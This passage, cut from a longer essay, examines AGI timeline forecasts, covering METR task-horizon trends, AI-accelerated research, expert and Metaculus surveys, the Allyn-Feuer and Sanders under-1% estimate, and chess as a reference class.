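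| Like modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Like neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | about 23 years | about 70 years |

Alexander gives the figures for the first two rows. The third applies the same formula to a possibility he thinks unlikely, since the brain is itself a neural network. LeCun's proposal keeps deep learning, so it belongs in one of the first two rows. Marcus also wants to keep deep learning but combine it with something else, so his row is less clear.

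The formula uses a single fact, the age of the last breakthrough, so it can't do much more than discourage confidence in either direction. It also estimates only when a comparable breakthrough will come, not whether it will supply what AI still lacks for general intelligence. Alexander thinks progress will if anything be faster, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI may soon do some of the research. He also expects a new method to spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist.

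He adds that the large laboratories won't risk much on new methods while scaling works, and that if it fails they will try existing proposals until one succeeds. Progress would then resume from where language models had stopped. That is likely if the new method builds on language models, as continual learning could, but much less likely if it starts from scratch. A learner with no human data would begin without language, arithmetic or any knowledge of people. AlphaGo Zero managed without human knowledge, but it had a perfect simulator of Go, and no such simulator of the world exists.

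## What each answer implies for forecasts

A forecaster who thinks the gap is one of degree can measure how fast AI systems are closing it and extend the trend to a date. If the gap is one of kind, closing it requires a new method, and the forecaster instead has to estimate how long it will take someone to discover one.

Some trend forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain, and work out when developers could afford it. These estimates are very loose. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives 80% odds that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of what the brain uses, in either direction, a range of 100 million to one. Many recent forecasts instead extend a trend in what AI systems can do.

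### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

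Growth has since been faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. On 20 November, it published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

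A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that takes 20 months, so a model released around May 2028 would have a horizon of a working year. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach that horizon at about the end of 2029.

Errors in the measured time horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about four months. If general intelligence required a horizon of ten years instead of one, the date would move back by another year. The forecast depends much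 more on whether the trend continues and whether it measures progress toward general intelligence.

### What a 50% horizon leaves out

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that these systems' main problem is reliability. The horizon is an average over very uneven results. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

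The longest measurements are the least reliable, because a test needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, which should make long measurements more reliable.

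Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent progress look more impressive. By Lee's figures, models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the range where difficulty barely rises, doubling every 6.3 months. They then took 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, progress was faster in the second period.

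A harder problem for the forecast is that METR's original tasks were mostly software tasks with clear instructions and results a program could check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to look at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. A field with a horizon a hundred times shorter would be only two years behind software if its horizon also doubled every 3.6 months.

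Work that needs judgement may not follow the trend at all. The new tests included some work of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own research work give a more sober picture than METR's tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share that agents completed without human help:

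| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure the 50% horizon was at most a few hours in October, compared with about a week in METR's tests. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, extending METR's trend gives dates for real research that are too early by a growing margin. If real work lags behind but the gap isn't widening, the dates slip by a year or so.

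### New ideas inside the trend

METR's trend covers several changes in how developers train and run models, so a forecaster can extend it without betting on scale alone. OpenAI recently published its models' pretraining loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that this loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The comparison may be distorted, because OpenAI had little text to test on and changed how its models split text into tokens.

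If the figures are roughly right, a forecaster who extended only the pretraining curve would have missed most of the progress. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. The trend stayed smooth partly because researchers found new ideas in time to sustain it. Extending it therefore assumes that they will keep finding useful ideas at about the same rate, which is a weaker assumption than that they need no more. The extrapolation fails if general intelligence needs a rarer kind of idea than any found since 2019.

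### A worked illustration

Suppose there is a probability s that present methods are enough, and that if they are, they produce general intelligence within ten years. Otherwise, a discovery is needed. Suppose it has a 5% chance of arriving each year and is sufficient as soon as it arrives. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so

chance of general intelligence within ten years = s + (1 − s) × 0.40

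These numbers are made up, and the table also shows what happens at other rates of discovery.

| Yearly chance of the discovery | s = 20% | s = 50% | s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 59% | 84% |
| 5% | 52% | 70% | 88% |
| 10% | 72% | 83% | 93% |

In the middle row, two people who are 60 percentage points apart on whether present methods suffice are only 36 points apart on the forecast. The sceptic still gives slightly better than even odds. For a sceptic, the rate of discovery matters more than the value of s, but there is little evidence about that rate. The rule Alexander used gives a 38% chance of a breakthrough comparable to modern deep learning within ten years, close to the 40% assumed here.

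The illustration leaves out several things that would lower the odds. Present methods might work in principle but cost too much, as Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning suggests. A discovery might need years of development, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. More than one discovery might be missing. If two are needed and each year brings at most one, again with a 5% chance, the chance of getting both within ten years is 8.6%, and the sceptic's forecast falls from 52% to 27%. Governments or companies could also halt the work.

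The main omission that could make the forecasts too low is that AI may speed up the research. METR staff spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Doubling the rate of discovery from 5% to 10% would raise the sceptic's forecast from 52% to 72%.

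But faster progress on benchmarks need not mean faster discovery of new methods, which depends on a kind of judgement that models still lack. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

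The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 researchers, most of them academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This is the best-known evidence that researchers expect a ceiling, but it implies little about dates. Someone who thinks scaling has a 20% chance would answer "unlikely", yet in the illustration that person still gives 52% odds within ten years. The question also doesn't specify how much an approach can change and still count as current. A respondent who answered "unlikely" with only larger pretraining runs in mind could see the success of reasoning models as confirming that answer.

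Forecasts of dates differ widely, partly because they predict different milestones. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone has stricter requirements, including a robot that can assemble a model car. About the same number of people answered each question, so much of the four-year gap presumably comes from the difference in definitions.

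The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher bar for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. A system could be general by most people's standards long before it met this definition.

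The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone. Its "automated coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its forecasts have moved a lot:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model. A significant reason was that it expected AI to speed up research less before that point.
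- By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Mother Jones quoted him as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". This would be a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

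These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but they show how strongly a trend forecast depends on the assumed speed-up from AI, which METR tried to measure. Other forecasters misjudged that speed-up too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that she made forecasts for 2026 in January and found within weeks that those for software engineering were much too conservative.

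Kokotajlo and Naam both care about AI's ability to do research, but they disagree about whether tests with checkable answers predict it. Better measurements of AI's research work would help settle that disagreement. They would do little to narrow the gap between the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts, much of which could disappear if both asked the same question.

### The forecast of less than 1%

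Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated their figure by listing ten steps that must all succeed by 2043, estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones had, and multiplying the probabilities.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
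| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't advise or cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The pair concede that multiplying that many almost guarantees a low result, but argue that each step is necessary and that they allowed for the links between steps.

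Only the first two steps concern whether AI needs a new method. If both were certain, the result would rise to just 1.7%. If cheap operation and capable robots were certain too, it would be about 17%. The low figure therefore comes mostly from the definition, which the pair took from the contest they were entering. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A human-level AI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it was too expensive. They thought such systems might well exist by 2043, and that their full definition would probably be met by 2100.

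The 2023 paper's software steps now look too pessimistic. It said that nobody knew how to build the algorithms, and it expressed doubt that AI could learn quickly without long practice in the real world. Models have since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people, though those games are small and last minutes. The cost step has held up better. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026. That is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day, though it may buy as much work as several people would do.

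### Chess as a reference class

Forecasters have used chess as a precedent for how quickly AI will pass through the human range and how far beyond it AI will go.

The history of chess programs is a poor guide to how fast current systems improve. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, because each doubling of hardware added little to a search program's strength. General language models gained some 600 rating points at chess in about a year, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to above the average tester's in about six months. However, these rapid gains followed decades of work on neural networks.

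Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite chess to show that superhuman skill has limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the game to show that AI can exceed human skill. It gives the best program's rating as 3643 and Carlsen's peak as 2882, which implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program. The two claims are compatible because programs play far better than the best humans, but no player can do better than perfect play, and the rules determine how much perfect play can achieve. Research and engineering have no known equivalent of a perfect game, so the limit in chess is weak evidence of how far AI could exceed human ability elsewhere.

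Lee expected AI to have much less room to surpass people outside games. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in 2023, he argued that chess misleads people because a program can calculate the consequences of a move, while most important work depends on knowledge. He predicted that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it had learned what people know. AI systems have since solved open Erdős problems, which is an exception, but mathematics is closer to chess than to most work because a program can check each step. Lee's argument is stronger for products, battles and experiments, where people find out what works by trying it.

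Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar distinction. AlphaZero could practise so much because moves cost almost nothing and a simple program could identify the winner. Driving offers no such cheap practice, and by 2023 Waymo had worked on it for 14 years without, in their judgement, matching human drivers. They doubted that AI would do so for what a human driver costs even by 2043. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers, so expensive practice slowed progress but did not stop it. A forecaster should therefore expect the latest dates for work where each attempt is slow and its result is hard to judge.
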